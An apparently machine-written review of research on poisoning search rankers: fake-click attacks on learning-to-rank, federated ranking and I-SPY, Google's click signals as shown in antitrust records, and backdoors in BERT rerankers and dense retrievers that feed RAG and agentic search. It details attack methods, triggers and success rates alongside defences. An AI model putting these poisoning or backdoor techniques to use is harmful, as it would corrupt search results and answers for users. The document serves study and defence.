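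Dou and colleagues argue that real spammers could hardly corrupt such a large share of queries. That is reasonable for someone who wants to ruin a search engine, but a seller who wants to promote one product needs to corrupt only a few queries. Many queries also take few fake clicks to corrupt. In another part of the study, Dou and colleagues removed the 2,354 training queries with fewer than 25 clicks from their random sample of 10,000. For any of these queries, 25 fake clicks in 46 days would have made any page the most popular.

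An operator could make this fraud harder by ignoring small differences in clicks. Pairs that differed by more than 500 clicks agreed much better with the human raters, but there were only about 253,000 of them, and the ranker got worse as Dou and colleagues raised the threshold. Having less data doesn't fully explain the loss, because among three groups with similar numbers of pairs, the group with the largest click differences trained the worst ranker. They suspect that such pairs are too obvious to teach the ranker much about difficult cases. A threshold this high would thus have reduced ranking quality more than the fraud it was meant to stop.

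### Promoting one page

O'Mahony and Smyth (2008), in *Collaborative web search*, measured the position of the page that the attacker wants to promote, which Dou and colleagues did not. They attacked I-SPY, a system that takes results from engines such as Google and moves as many as three pages to the top of the first screen if members of the same community clicked on them for similar queries. I-SPY stores how often people chose each page for each query and calculates scores from these counts, without training a model.

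Two queries are similar if they share enough words:

similarity = words in both queries / words in either query

To score a page, I-SPY takes each similar past query for which someone clicked the page and calculates the page's share of the clicks. It then averages these shares, giving more weight to more similar queries.

Suppose someone searches for "java xml object". Earlier users who made the same search clicked page A three times and page B once, so A scores 0.75 and B scores 0.25. An attacker is the only person who has searched for "java xml", and he clicked his own page. The two queries have a similarity of 2/3, and his page has 100% of the clicks for "java xml", so it scores 1 and ranks first. It would still beat page A if A had 300 clicks out of 400, because the formula uses each page's share of the clicks and ignores the number of clicks.

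O'Mahony and Smyth tested this on 4,744 queries from 50 employees of a software company. The attacker chose a word, entered fake queries that contained it, either alone or with one other common word, and clicked on his page each time. O'Mahony and Smyth assumed that the page contained these words and that the underlying engines would therefore return it, so the attack still depends on getting the page into the candidate set. With 12 fake queries, the page reached the top three in 14% of genuine searches that contained the chosen word. With about 950, a fifth of the size of the log, it did so in 35%.

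The word's popularity made little difference. The rate was 35.5% for "java", which appeared in 411 genuine queries, and averaged 32.3% for 31 words that appeared in ten queries each. That fits the scoring formula, since honest clicks on other queries can't lower a page's 100% share for a query that only the attacker has used. The main limit on the attack was that I-SPY used only past queries with a similarity above 0.5, and a fake query of one or two words often falls short of that when a genuine query has three or more.

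When the attacker tried to promote his page for every search, about 950 fake queries got it into the top three only 7% of the time. I-SPY was much less resistant with other settings. When it used the five most similar past queries instead of a fixed threshold, half as many fake queries got the page into the top three for 43% of all searches. In the attack on a single word, the page reached the top almost every time if I-SPY used more than one similar past query. Using only the most similar query gave the best protection but produced the least useful recommendations for genuine users.

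These results are compatible with those of Dou and colleagues. If a word appears in ten of the 4,744 queries and the attacker reaches the top three in 14% of the searches for it, the attack changes one or two searches and hardly affects the average quality over the whole log. But those may be the only searches that matter to an attacker who sells something to people who type that word.

Twelve fake queries are 0.25% of the log, but they outnumber the genuine queries for a word that appears ten times. I-SPY didn't record who had made which choice, so its operator couldn't have noticed that all twelve came from one person. Fifty employees are also a much smaller community than the users of a public search engine. The 14% figure therefore applies more to systems that store clicks separately for each query than to web search in general.

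### Training without collecting the clicks

Some organisations cannot put their clicks into a common log. Hospitals, for example, may want to build a shared ranker for finding patients with a rare disease, but the law can forbid them to share records. Federated online learning to rank lets them train the ranker together without sharing those records. *Effective and Secure Federated Online Learning to Rank* (Wang, 2024) describes a system in which each participant, called a client, keeps its documents, queries and clicks to itself. A central server sends every client the current ranker. Each client searches with it, trains it further on its own clicks and returns the new weights. The server combines these weights into one ranker and sends it to the clients, which repeat the process.

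The usual way to combine them is a weighted average:

w_global = the sum over clients u of (N_u / N) × w_u

where w_u is the set of weights from client u, N_u is the number of searches it learned from, and N is the total. This protects privacy, but it also means that the server can't inspect the clicks for fraud. It sees only the weights that result from them.

Wang and Zuccon (2023), in *An Analysis of Untargeted Poisoning Attack and Defense Methods*, tested what happens when some clients are malicious. The attacker aimed to make the ranker worse for everybody, without promoting any particular page, and controlled one to four of the ten clients. In each of 10,000 rounds, every client made five searches and saw ten results for each, so each malicious client contributed 50,000 of the 500,000 searches.

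The queries, documents and relevance grades came from four public datasets. The smallest, MQ2007, has 1,700 queries. The other three, MSLR-WEB10k, Yahoo and Istella-S, come from commercial search engines and each have 10,000 to 33,000 queries. The datasets describe each document with 46 to 700 numbers and contain no clicks, so Wang and Zuccon simulated them. They used a linear ranker and a small neural network, both far simpler than a cross-encoder. In her thesis, Wang suggests federated training of rankers based on pretrained language models as future work.

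### Clients that click on the wrong results

Wang and Zuccon simulated three types of honest user. A "perfect" user examines all ten results and never clicks on an irrelevant one. A "navigational" user wants one good page and often stops after finding it, while an "informational" user clicks on many things and gives the least reliable feedback. Malicious clients reverse the behaviour of the perfect user. These are the probabilities for the datasets with five relevance grades:

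| User | Clicks on an irrelevant result | Clicks on a perfect result | Stops after clicking on a perfect result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Navigational | 5% | 95% | 90% |
| Informational | 40% | 90% | 50% |
| Malicious | 100% | 0% | 0% |

More malicious clients did more damage in every setting. With navigational or informational users, 20% of clients were enough to affect the ranker significantly. With perfect users, the losses became considerable only when the attacker controlled a larger share. Wang and Zuccon plot the losses as curves without giving figures in the text, so their "significant" effect is hard to compare with the 0.005 that Dou and colleagues measured.

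The table helps explain why malicious clients outvote informational users so easily. Informational users click on a perfect result 50 percentage points more often than on an irrelevant one, whereas malicious clients click on the perfect result 100 points less often. If two clients in ten are malicious, the overall difference is 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 100 = 20 points in favour of the perfect result. Among perfect users, the attacker needs four clients in ten to reduce the difference to 20 points. With four malicious clients in ten among informational users, the difference is −10 points, so irrelevant results get more clicks than perfect ones.

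This calculation doesn't explain the result for navigational users, whose clicks are nearly as accurate as those of perfect users. The reason may be that they stop early. A navigational user who clicks on a perfect result at the top usually leaves without looking at the other nine, while a malicious client always goes through the whole list. A malicious search can therefore give the ranker more information than an honest one.

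The malicious clients in the simulation know the official relevance grade of every document. A real attacker would have to guess, though a person can usually tell that a page is irrelevant by reading it. The attack requires no technical skill, since any participant can click on bad results.

### Clients that alter their updates

A client that controls its own software can also send the server false weights without faking any clicks. Wang and Zuccon took two methods for doing this from research on other kinds of federated learning.

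The Little Is Enough method makes a change small enough to pass for ordinary variation. The malicious clients calculate the average μ and standard deviation σ of their own honest updates, then all send μ − zσ, where z depends on the number of clients. Suppose the honest clients send values around 1.0 for some weight, with a standard deviation of 0.12, and z is 1. If two of ten clients are malicious, they send 0.88, and the average falls only to about 0.98. In the experiments, this method did less damage than false clicks in every case except the Yahoo data with perfect users and four malicious clients.

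Fang's attack, named after the first author of the paper that introduced it, is more aggressive. The attacker works out which way the honest clients would move each weight and pushes it the other way. If a weight is 0.5 and the honest clients would raise it to 1.0, he sends a value below 0.5. He chooses how far below to suit the server's defence, so that his update is most likely to get through. Against the same defence, this attack was more successful than false clicks.

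Fang's attack works best if the attacker can see the updates of all clients, an assumption Wang and Zuccon consider unrealistic. With one or two malicious clients, this knowledge made a clear difference. With three or four, the attacker did about as well using only the updates from his own clients, because he could estimate the others' updates well enough from them.

A malicious client might also exaggerate how many searches it had made, because the averaging formula gives more weight to clients that report more searches. If eight honest clients report five searches each and two malicious ones report 45 each, the malicious clients have 90/130, or 69%, of the total weight. The experiments didn't test this attack, since all clients reported five searches. A server could prevent it by weighting all clients equally.

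### Defences and their cost

The server can replace the plain average with a rule that gives less influence to unusual updates. Wang and Zuccon tested four such rules. To see how they differ, suppose that for one weight, eight honest clients send 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1 and 1.2, and two malicious clients each send −1.

| Rule | What the server keeps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | The mean of all ten values | 0.60 |
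| Krum | The one update closest to its six nearest neighbours | 1.00 |
| Multi-Krum | The mean of the eight updates closest to their neighbours | 1.00 |
| Trimmed mean | The mean after removing the two highest and two lowest values | 0.95 |
| Median | The middle value | 0.95 |

All four rules work here because the honest clients' values are close together. If those values ranged from −2 to 4, a value of −1 would not stand out. Informational users create roughly this situation because their noisy clicks produce very different updates. The attacker then benefits from this wider spread as well as from the weaker honest signal.

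Krum generally worked well against false clicks when the attacker controlled at least two clients. With only one malicious client, it helped only on Istella-S. With informational users, it also failed on MSLR-WEB10k when four clients were malicious, and on MQ2007 however many were malicious. Multi-Krum did slightly better than Krum with navigational users and worse with informational ones. Trimmed mean and median were generally weaker than both, except on MQ2007, and gave little or no protection when users were informational and the attacker controlled many clients.

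Fang's attack reversed this order and was more successful against Krum and Multi-Krum than against trimmed mean and median. Krum adopts one client's update and discards the rest, so if it selects the attacker's update, that update becomes the new ranker. Under the median, an extreme value from one client can only shift the result as far as a neighbouring value. An operator who doesn't know which attack to expect therefore has no obvious choice among the four.

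Three of the defences need to know how many clients are malicious. Wang and Zuccon supplied the true number, but a real operator would have to guess it. If the operator set the trimmed mean to remove one value at each end and there were two attackers, one of the false values would stay in.

Some rules make the ranker worse when nobody is attacking. Krum clearly does, which isn't surprising, since it learns from five searches in each round and throws away the other 45. Wang and Zuccon name the median as the other such rule when they describe the experiment, but the trimmed mean in their list of findings. With one malicious client in ten, the loss from using Krum was greater than the benefit. They suggest that operators might do better to switch a defence on only after detecting an attack, though this would require a reliable detector.

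After identifying a malicious client, an operator still has to remove what the ranker learned from it. Wang's thesis proposes a way to do this without retraining from scratch, using stored copies of the clients' earlier updates. She also uses poisoning to check whether the removal works, because the damage a malicious client caused should disappear along with its contribution.

### Why the simulations look milder than the proofs

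In the proofs, a tiny share of false feedback could ruin a ranker. About 530 fake users in 100,000 visits made one UCB ranker lose nearly half of its clicks. In the experiment by Dou and colleagues, fraud in half of all training queries lowered ranking quality by less than 1%. Much of this contrast arises because the proofs concern a single query, while the experiment averaged over many. If the results for one of 10,000 queries became completely useless, the average would fall by only 0.0001. An average loss of 0.005 is therefore compatible with complete success on the few queries that an attacker cares about.

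How the ranker stores what it learns probably matters just as much. Bandit algorithms and I-SPY keep a separate record for each item on each query, so false clicks directly change the record that decides the item's position, and clicks on other queries can't correct it. The network that Dou and colleagues trained keeps no record of individual pages, so it can raise a fraudulent page only by changing weights that also affect millions of honest pairs. Osmot has both page-specific and shared weights. Dou and colleagues also mention earlier research that gave the ranker click data as an input feature. In such a system, fake clicks could raise a page's score without retraining.

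The attackers also differ in what they can do. Many of the bandit attacks depend on editing clicks, whereas in the simulations the attacker mostly adds clicks while honest ones keep arriving. Federated learning limits the attacker's influence further, because a client with a tenth of the weight keeps that share no matter how many clicks it produces. A click farm that feeds a central log has no such limit unless the operator filters its clicks.

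A bandit algorithm's mistake can also outlast the attack, because the ranker stops showing an item it underrates and so gets no new clicks on it. Dou and colleagues trained once on a fixed log, so their ranker had no influence on later clicks. The federated rankers do update continually, but Wang and Zuccon kept the malicious clients in for all 10,000 rounds and didn't test how quickly the ranker would recover if those clients left. It might recover fairly soon, since each weight affects many documents and honest clicks on any of them can correct it.

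An experiment would settle more of this if it took a ranker with shared weights, added a realistic number of fake visits for one page on a few queries, and recorded both that page's position and the average quality for everyone else. Dou and colleagues measured the average quality, and O'Mahony and Smyth measured the position, but on very different systems.

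## Records of click manipulation in deployed search engines and marketplaces

Google ranks web pages partly by what earlier users clicked on. The company avoided confirming this for years, and much of the public evidence comes from the US government's antitrust case against it. Court records from South Korea show that people sell software that uses fake activity to raise a page in search results, but the records contain much less information about whether it works.

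### Clicks in Google's ranking

In 2024 a federal court ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in web search. The judge ruled on remedies a year later, in Mehta (2025), *United States v. Google LLC*. One question was which data Google should share with its rivals, so the case produced unusually detailed accounts of how Google uses its records of user behaviour.

Navboost is one of the main systems that use these records. It measures how often users click on a given page for a given query, broken down by location and device type, using the latest 13 months of data. Google engineer Pandu Nayak gave this definition to an expert witness and Google's lawyers, according to the notes in the US Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025). The judge's opinion gives the same 13-month figure, in a passage that Search Engine Roundtable's *New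 Court Docs* reproduces.

Nayak also described Navboost as a lookup table from queries to documents, so it resembles I-SPY and the bandit algorithms more than the neural network that Dou and colleagues trained. Suppose people search for a phrase 200 times a month, or 2,600 times in 13 months, and 2% of those searches lead to a click on a certain page, for a total of 52 clicks. If an attacker adds 100 fake searches, each with a click on the page, the page's click rate rises to 152 in 2,700, or 5.6%. Without a filter, the fake clicks would stay in the table for 13 months. For a phrase a thousand times as popular, the attacker would need 100,000 fake searches to get the same rise.

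Because the click counts are separate for each location and device, fake clicks from desktop computers in one country may not affect results for people who search on phones elsewhere, but each count is smaller and takes fewer fake clicks to change.

On a second call, the engineer Hyung-Jin Kim, who spent many years developing Navboost, named three large components of the score: topicality, Navboost and quality. According to the US Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025), topicality, the match between page and query, combines links to the page, the words on it and clicks. The click part has historically measured how long users stayed on a page before returning to the results. Click data thus seem to enter the score in at least two ways, through topicality and Navboost. Quality depends mostly on the website, so extra clicks for one query may not raise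 the ranking of a page from a site that Google distrusts.

The public versions of both documents hide the formulas, but Kim did explain how engineers shape many of the signals. They often pass the raw number through a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, and choose where its steep part lies. Take a curve that runs from 0 to 1 with its midpoint at 100 clicks:

signal = 1 / (1 + exp(−(clicks − 100) / 10))

Ten more clicks raise the signal by 0.01 if the page already has 50, by 0.24 if it has 95, and by less than 0.01 if it has 150. An attacker who doesn't know the curve could buy many clicks that have almost no effect. Kim says a leak of internal documents revealed the names of some components but not their curves or thresholds. He also claims that rivals could easily work these out from Google's click logs. That claim supported Google's case against sharing the logs, so it deserves some caution.

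### What Google told the public

At the trial in September 2023, a former Google engineer explained why the company acknowledged using clicks to evaluate its search systems but tried to avoid confirming that it used them to rank results. Google didn't want to give a clear signal to people who might manipulate them. It told employees in an internal slide not to discuss the matter with outsiders. The engineer called this position debatable because practically everyone already knew and, in his words, "We're already being attacked."

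This is direct testimony from inside a large search engine that people attack its click data. In open court, he gave no figures for the attacks and did not say whether any had changed a ranking. Nayak told the expert that clicks are "easily manipulated" and gave this as one reason Google doesn't simply rank pages by predicted clicks. Both men knew the system well, but neither statement describes a particular campaign.

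Clicks may also have become less important. In an internal presentation from about 2020, the engineer who testified in 2023 described learning from logs as the main mechanism behind ranking. He told the court that the presentation was meant to cheer up the logging team during the pandemic, and that an important later system used no user data. Nayak said that Google's machine learning models need less and less data, in some cases 60 or 90 days of it.

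One of these models, RankEmbed, is a bi-encoder. According to the remedies opinion, as quoted by Search Engine Journal, RankEmbed and its successor are trained on scores from human raters and a share of 70 days of search logs. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google FastSearch Is Faster Than Google Search* reports that, according to the same opinion, Google uses signals from RankEmbed in FastSearch, a faster search system that supplies its Gemini language models with web results. False clicks that got past Google's filters might therefore influence the results Gemini receives, if RankEmbed is trained on the clicks in those logs. But all queries share RankEmbed's weights, as in the network that Dou and colleagues trained, so a few false clicks may affect it less than they affect Navboost.

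Microsoft has also used clicks. Mikhail Parakhin, a Microsoft executive, testified that when users click on results for a query and quickly come back, the search engine learns which results are good and can memorise them. The plaintiffs quote him in their proposed findings, *Google's Contracts Harm Competition In The General Search Services Market*, to show that Google's scale gives it an advantage, but he was describing a benefit that any search engine could get from repeated queries.

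### Measuring a departure from normal behaviour

An operator needs to know what ordinary clicks look like before it can find fraudulent ones. In *Learning User Interaction Models for Predicting Web Search Result Preferences*, a 2006 Microsoft study, Agichtein, Brill and colleagues assumed that user behaviour is always noisy and looked for how behaviour on a particular query departs from the expected noise. Their method predicted users' preferences between results more accurately than earlier methods, and including behaviour other than clicks improved the predictions further. They named click-spam detection as one possible use.

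Suppose that results in sixth place usually get clicks from 4% of the people who see the page. After 2,000 showings, a result there should have about 80 clicks. Chance typically moves this number by

√(2,000 × 0.04 × 0.96) ≈ 8.8

so anything between 60 and 100 would be unremarkable. If the result has 140 clicks, it is 6.8 standard deviations above the expected number, and chance is no longer a plausible explanation.

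A ranker would count these 60 extra clicks as evidence of relevance, while a fraud detector would flag them as possible fraud. A result that gets far more clicks than its position predicts may be much better than the ones above it, which is what the ranker is supposed to learn, or it may belong to someone who has hired a click farm. The operator can't tell which from the total and has to look at who clicked.

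Click fraud is harder to detect on rare queries. A result shown 20 times with 0.8 expected clicks will get five or more by chance about one time in a thousand. If a search engine has a million such results, about a thousand of them will look this suspicious without any fraud, so an attacker who buys five clicks for one rare query can hide among them.

### Google's patent on click spam

*Detecting click spam* (Diligenti and Federici, 2014), a patent that Google filed in 2007, describes a system that looks for users whose behaviour is abnormal. It groups log entries by user identifier, such as a cookie or an IP address, and calculates statistics for each one, including the number of clicks per query, the median time spent on a clicked page, the positions of the clicked results and the share of clicks on advertisements. It then compares each statistic with a model of typical behaviour and counts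 how many fall outside the normal range. Too few image searches can count as a deviation, for example, because a program that only searches for one phrase never looks for pictures.

In the patent's example, most IP addresses have either very few deviations or very many. The system divides them into zones and gives less weight to clicks from the more deviant ones. Applied to the result with 140 clicks, the example weights could work as follows:

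| Deviations at the address | Clicks | Weight | Clicks counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 80 | 1 | 80 |
| First zone | 20 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Second zone | 20 | 0.3 | 6 |
| Third zone | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 140 | | 96 |

The adjusted count is only 1.8 standard deviations above 80, so most of the apparent evidence for the result is gone. Gradual weights also limit the harm from mistakes. Clicks from a university whose students share one IP address may look very odd, and the system can give them less weight without discarding them all.

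Diligenti and Federici combine this method with several other safeguards. The system can ignore clicks from new or invalid cookies, limit how many clicks one cookie or address may contribute for a query in an hour or a day, and cap its "votes" for any query-result pair. It can also treat clicks for a query as suspect if nearly all the people who typed it have recently issued cookies or use a language that is unusual for that query, even if each person looks normal.

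These safeguards would stop O'Mahony and Smyth's attacker, who entered all of his fake queries himself. A cap of one vote per person would reduce his 12 clicks on a result to one. Sixty hired people who each click once on their own phones would be much harder to catch, since their cookies are old and the rest of their searches are genuine. The patent's stated aim is only to make large-scale manipulation require a lot of time and money.

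An attacker could also try to shift the model's baseline for normal behaviour by flooding the log. The system can counter this by removing highly deviant users from the data before building the model, and by rebuilding the model every day, week or month. The system still depends on most users being honest, at least at the start.

The patent gives no detection rates and does not prove that Google ever used the method. It was filed at least 19 years ago, so Google may have since developed a better method, and fraudsters may have adapted.

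### Attempts to buy a higher rank

The Supreme Court of Korea (2021) decided a case against five people charged over software for manipulating online platforms. One program was meant to put chosen posts near the top of the results on Naver, a large South Korean search portal. The defendants sold licences to buyers, who were to run the program themselves. Another program sent false clicks to a video platform to inflate the viewer counts of particular broadcasts.

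The courts convicted defendants over the viewer counts but acquitted them over the Naver program. Investigators had not established when or where buyers ran the program, what false information it sent or how much. Once a buyer had permission to use it, the program could run on his own computer or phone without contacting the sellers' server, which apparently kept no record of its use. The case therefore shows that there was a market for higher positions on Naver, but it provides no figures for clicks, changes in position or duration.

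The program also worked at roughly the speed of an ordinary user, so a filter based only on the rate of searches might have missed it. The courts mentioned this speed, and the lack of evidence that the program had disrupted any servers, when they rejected a separate charge of distributing malicious software.

In 2021 the Supreme Court of Korea restated a rule from a 2009 judgment. Sending false clicks to a search portal is a completed offence once they enter the statistics that help determine search rank, whether or not the rank changes. A conviction would therefore not prove that the clicks affected the ranking, which is the question for ranking research.

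Advertising click fraud is a separate problem from click poisoning. Kim, in *A Man in His 60s Fined 3 Million Won for Clicking Site*, reports that the head of a document appraisal company clicked a competitor's paid listing on Naver about 380 times in July 2017. Each click cost the competitor money, and together they drove its advertisement out of the listings. The Supreme Court of Korea upheld his fine.

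This record gives a number of clicks and an effect, but the effect came from the advertising charges, not from a ranker learning that the site was irrelevant. If the man had clicked 380 times on his competitor's unpaid result instead, a click-based ranker might well have moved it up. Advertising fraud is also easier to document because the victim receives a bill, whereas a company that drops from third place to ninth in the unpaid results may never learn why.

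In app stores and online shops, the effect of clicks alone would be harder to measure because sellers can also buy fake installs, orders and reviews, all of which may affect an item's position. If a seller buys several of these at once and the product rises, it is unclear how much the clicks contributed.

### Marketers' tests and sellers' promises

Search marketers sometimes run their own tests of how clicks affect rankings. Typically, a marketer asks a group of followers to search for a phrase and click on a chosen result, then records its position over the next few hours or days. If the result climbs, the marketer concludes that the clicks worked.

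Such a test usually has no control group. Suppose a result of this kind moves up at least one place on 20% of ordinary days. If 50 marketers each run a one-day test and only the successful ones publish, about ten reports of success will appear even if clicks have no effect. The request may also lead some followers to link to the page or visit it later for their own reasons.

A page's position is also difficult to measure. Search engines adapt results to the user and location, so a marketer who often visits his own page may see it ranked higher than other people do. Google also changes its ranking frequently and tests new versions on some users, so a page can rise during a click experiment for reasons unrelated to the clicks.

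A better test would take 40 similar pages, choose 20 at random to receive clicks, and check the rankings of all 40 from devices with no search history. If 12 of the clicked pages rose and only four of the others did, the difference would be hard to explain by chance. But running this test on a public search engine would mislead real users and might be a crime under the Korean rule.

Claims by people who sell clicks are even weaker evidence. A seller can show only the customers whose pages rose, and may provide links or new text along with the clicks. In the Korean case, the sellers apparently couldn't tell from their own server whether a buyer had run the program, so they would have had little basis for claiming a success rate.

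### No confirmed backdoor in a deployed reranker

As of October 2026, no backdoored reranker appears to have been publicly confirmed in a deployed search or retrieval system. This absence is weaker evidence of safety than it would be for many other kinds of attack. Fake clicks are recorded in logs, but a backdoor shows no unusual behavior until someone uses the trigger. Even then, users see only one bad result near the top, which often happens without an attacker.

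An operator searching for the trigger would first have to guess its length. BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 tokens, and *Sentence-BERT* reported a speed of about 210 pairs a second when the model reads both texts together. At that speed, adding each token in turn to one passage and scoring it against one query would take a little over two minutes. Testing every two-token sequence would take about seven weeks, and every three-token sequence about 4,000 years. Full passages would take longer, because the reported speed was for short sentences. If the backdoor also requires a certain word in the query, the operator would have to repeat the search for many queries.

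A search for single tokens is therefore practical and would probably have found the "cf" in the experiment by Tong and colleagues. It would also find harmless words, since "aspirin" should raise a passage's score for a query about aspirin. As with STRIP, the operator could screen these out by testing each word with many unrelated queries.

Operators probably seldom go beyond testing on clean queries, and a model with a good backdoor passes those tests. In the US Department of Justice notes, Kim explained that Google's engineers have tried to keep most ranking signals simple enough to analyse, so that they know what to fix when something breaks. He named RankBrain and DeepRank, which are based on language models, as exceptions. A newer system, eDeepRank, is meant to break signals from language models into parts that people can understand. That might help engineers spot a passage that scores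 highly for no visible reason, although Kim did not mention backdoors.

The lack of reports is only weak evidence that no backdoored reranker is in use if such backdoors rarely become public. Suppose someone initially puts the chance that one is in use somewhere at 50%. If such a backdoor had a 90% chance of becoming public, the absence of reports should lower that estimate to 9%. If the chance were only 5%, the estimate should fall to 49%. Nobody knows the true chance of discovery, but it is probably closer to 5% for a backdoor triggered by a secret phrase in a model that few people examine.

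## Experiments on whole pipelines and what the language model reads

In a RAG system, a planted passage does harm only if it changes the answer. The retriever must find it, the reranker must keep it, and the language model must use it. Researchers have measured answers in pipelines with a backdoored retriever and in pipelines with poisoned documents, but no study has turned up that measures them in a pipeline with a backdoored reranker. Tong and colleagues evaluated only the ranked list, and none of the click-poisoning studies described above measured a language model's answers. Any estimate of a corrupted reranker's effect on answers therefore has to rest on experiments with other parts of the pipeline.

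### The chance of changing an answer

For one planted passage and one query, the chance that the attack succeeds is

P(retrieved) × P(kept by the reranker, given retrieved) × P(answer follows, given read)

In an example with invented values, the retriever returns the passage for 30% of the queries the attacker targets, and the language model adopts the passage's claim 60% of the times it reads the passage. A sound reranker keeps the passage 5% of the time, and a triggered reranker keeps it 97% of the time, close to the 96.9% first-place rate in the BERT experiment. A backdoor in the retriever would raise the retrieval rate to 95%.

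| Invented example | Retrieved | Kept | Answer follows | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models sound | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| Reranker triggered | 0.30 | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| Retriever triggered | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Both triggered | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.55 |

Triggering the reranker's backdoor makes the attack about 19 times as likely to succeed, but it still fails for five queries in six. Even a reranker backdoor that always worked would hardly do better, since 0.30 × 1 × 0.60 is 0.18. The attacker would gain more by rewriting the passage so that the retriever finds it more often. A backdoor in the retriever alone helps little here, because a reranker without one removes most of the passages that the backdoor brings in.

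If the trigger is in the query, these figures apply only to searches that contain it. If one search in 100 contains the trigger, a success rate of 17% means that 0.17% of all searches get a changed answer. False clicks also work by raising the chance that the reranker keeps a passage, though the effect is often limited to one passage and one query.

The probabilities depend on one another. A clean reranker tends to keep passages that look like good answers, and a language model is probably more likely to use the claims in those than in passages promoted by a backdoor. A rate of 0.60 measured with a clean reranker may therefore overstate the rate when a backdoor is triggered.

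### A retriever that responds to grammatical errors

Long, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Whispers in Grammars*, planted the retriever backdoor mentioned earlier, which responds to grammatical errors. (The paper has also circulated as *Backdoor Attacks on Dense Retrieval via Public and Unintentional Triggers*.) They put errors into both the query and its answering passage in 20% of the training pairs, copying 27 types of error from essays by learners of English. Every pair remained a correct match, so this is clean-label poisoning. They then added errors to 10,000 of the 21 million Wikipedia passages in the collection, or 0.048%, to stand in for the attacker's documents.

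A bi-encoder never reads the query and the passage together, but it can still learn a trigger that needs both. Suppose that errors add a vector u to the query's embedding and v to the passage's. The score becomes

(E_Q(q) + u) · (E_P(p) + v) = E_Q(q) · E_P(p) + E_Q(q) · v + u · E_P(p) + u · v

If clean text leaves one dimension of the embedding unused and both u and v point along it, the two middle terms are zero. Only u · v remains, and it appears only when both texts contain errors. For example, a clean query at (0.6, 0.8, 0) scores 1.02 with its correct passage at (0.5, 0.9, 0) and 0.22 with an unrelated passage containing errors at (0.1, 0.2, 1). An error in the query moves it to (0.6, 0.8, 1), which raises the unrelated passage's score to 1.22, above the correct passage's 1.02.

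Long and colleagues counted a success when at least one of the 10,000 passages appeared among the top results.

| Dataset | Top 5, query with errors | Top 50, query with errors | Top 50, clean query |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 52.2% | 74.0% | 6.1% |
| TriviaQA | 41.9% | 73.5% | 4.7% |
| Natural Questions | 18.9% | 46.0% | 2.3% |
| WebQuestions | 12.5% | 35.3% | 3.7% |
| CuratedTREC | 8.8% | 31.1% | 3.6% |

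Fifty passages picked at random would include one of the attacker's about 2.4% of the time, and a retriever without the backdoor came close, at 1.6% to 2.2%. The backdoor is therefore nearly invisible on clean queries. The main results don't show how a retriever without the backdoor handles queries with errors, so part of the effect may come from a natural similarity between texts with errors. The success rate also counts retrieval of any of the attacker's 10,000 passages, and promoting one particular page would be much harder.

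The attack's success depended heavily on the developer's choice of negative examples. When Long and colleagues trained only against "hard negatives", which share words with the query but don't contain the answer, success in the top five on WebQuestions rose from 12.5% to 59.9%. The attacker's passages then also appeared for 14.5% of clean queries, which would make the backdoor easier to notice. Long and colleagues explain that in ordinary training, poisoned passages also serve as wrong answers to other poisoned queries, which teaches the model that shared errors aren't enough to make a passage match a query. A strong effect seems to require both using hard negatives and removing those wrong answers. Removing them raised success from 10.3% to 50.1% when half of the negatives were hard, but only from 3.5% to 8.4% when none were.

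Rerankers usually train on the same kind of example. The irrelevant passage in an MS MARCO triple comes from the passages retrieved for the query, so it is often close to the topic, and it would seldom contain the attacker's trigger. In the two-weight ranker, the model learned little about the trigger from clean-label examples because the passage's content already explained its label. When the irrelevant passage is close to the topic, content explains less of the label and the trigger explains more. Clean-label poisoning might therefore work better on a real reranker than the two-weight ranker suggests, but nobody appears to have tested this.

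Long and colleagues measured only retrieval, without a reranker or generated answers. If a reranker followed, the top-50 column would matter more than the top-5 column, because it shows how often a bad passage gets into a candidate set of that size. In the SQuAD test, a bad passage reached the top 50 for three queries in four. But most of these passages are unrelated to the question, so a sound cross-encoder would probably rank them near the bottom.

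*Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) measures the answers produced by agentic search, in which a language model decides for itself what to look up, often over several rounds. With a backdoored retriever, adding the trigger to a question lowered the answers' F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answers, by 18.8 to 30.9 points. The drop appeared with two retrievers, two datasets and three triggers. On questions without the trigger, the score changed by less than two points in either direction.

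The trigger can also be a word that people already use. On 90 unaltered questions containing "author", F1 was 13.9 to 34.7 points lower than with the original retrievers. This attack only ruins answers, which is easier than steering them towards a chosen claim. But it shows that damage at the retrieval stage can persist through several rounds of searching by a language model.

### How attacks on the two stages differ

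| | Backdoored retriever | Backdoored reranker |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | The whole collection | The candidate set |
| Last word on the order | Only if no reranker follows | Yes |
| Stored index | Comes from the backdoored encoder | Stays as it was |
| Trigger | Shifts the query's vector, the passage's vector or both | Any combination of words in the pair |
| What a defender can inspect | A vector for every passage, before any search | Scores for the candidates, after each search |

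A retriever is slower to corrupt and to repair than a reranker because its index holds passage vectors from one particular encoder. If an attacker replaces that encoder, the operator has to encode the collection again before the new model works properly, and then once more with a clean model after discovering the backdoor. At an assumed 1,000 passages a second, encoding 21 million passages would take about six hours. If the attacker alters only the query encoder, the old index stays in use. A reranker stores nothing about the collection, so a replacement model, backdoored or clean, takes effect at the next search.

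A defender can also examine the stored vectors for odd clusters, or for passages that lie close to many unrelated queries. Simple checks on the text itself may not be enough. Long and colleagues scored passages by the probability that GPT-2, a language model, assigned to their wording. Passages with planted errors scored much like the rest of Wikipedia, while those from an older attack that strings together unnatural words stood out clearly.

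With a reranker, the defender has fewer texts to examine and less time to do it. He can compare the order before and after reranking and flag passages that jumped a long way, but this can also flag legitimate passages, since the reranker is meant to move them. A better check is to score the same candidates with a second reranker from another source. At the 210 pairs a second that *Sentence-BERT* reported for short texts, scoring 150 candidates would take about 0.7 seconds.

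### Sound rerankers as filters

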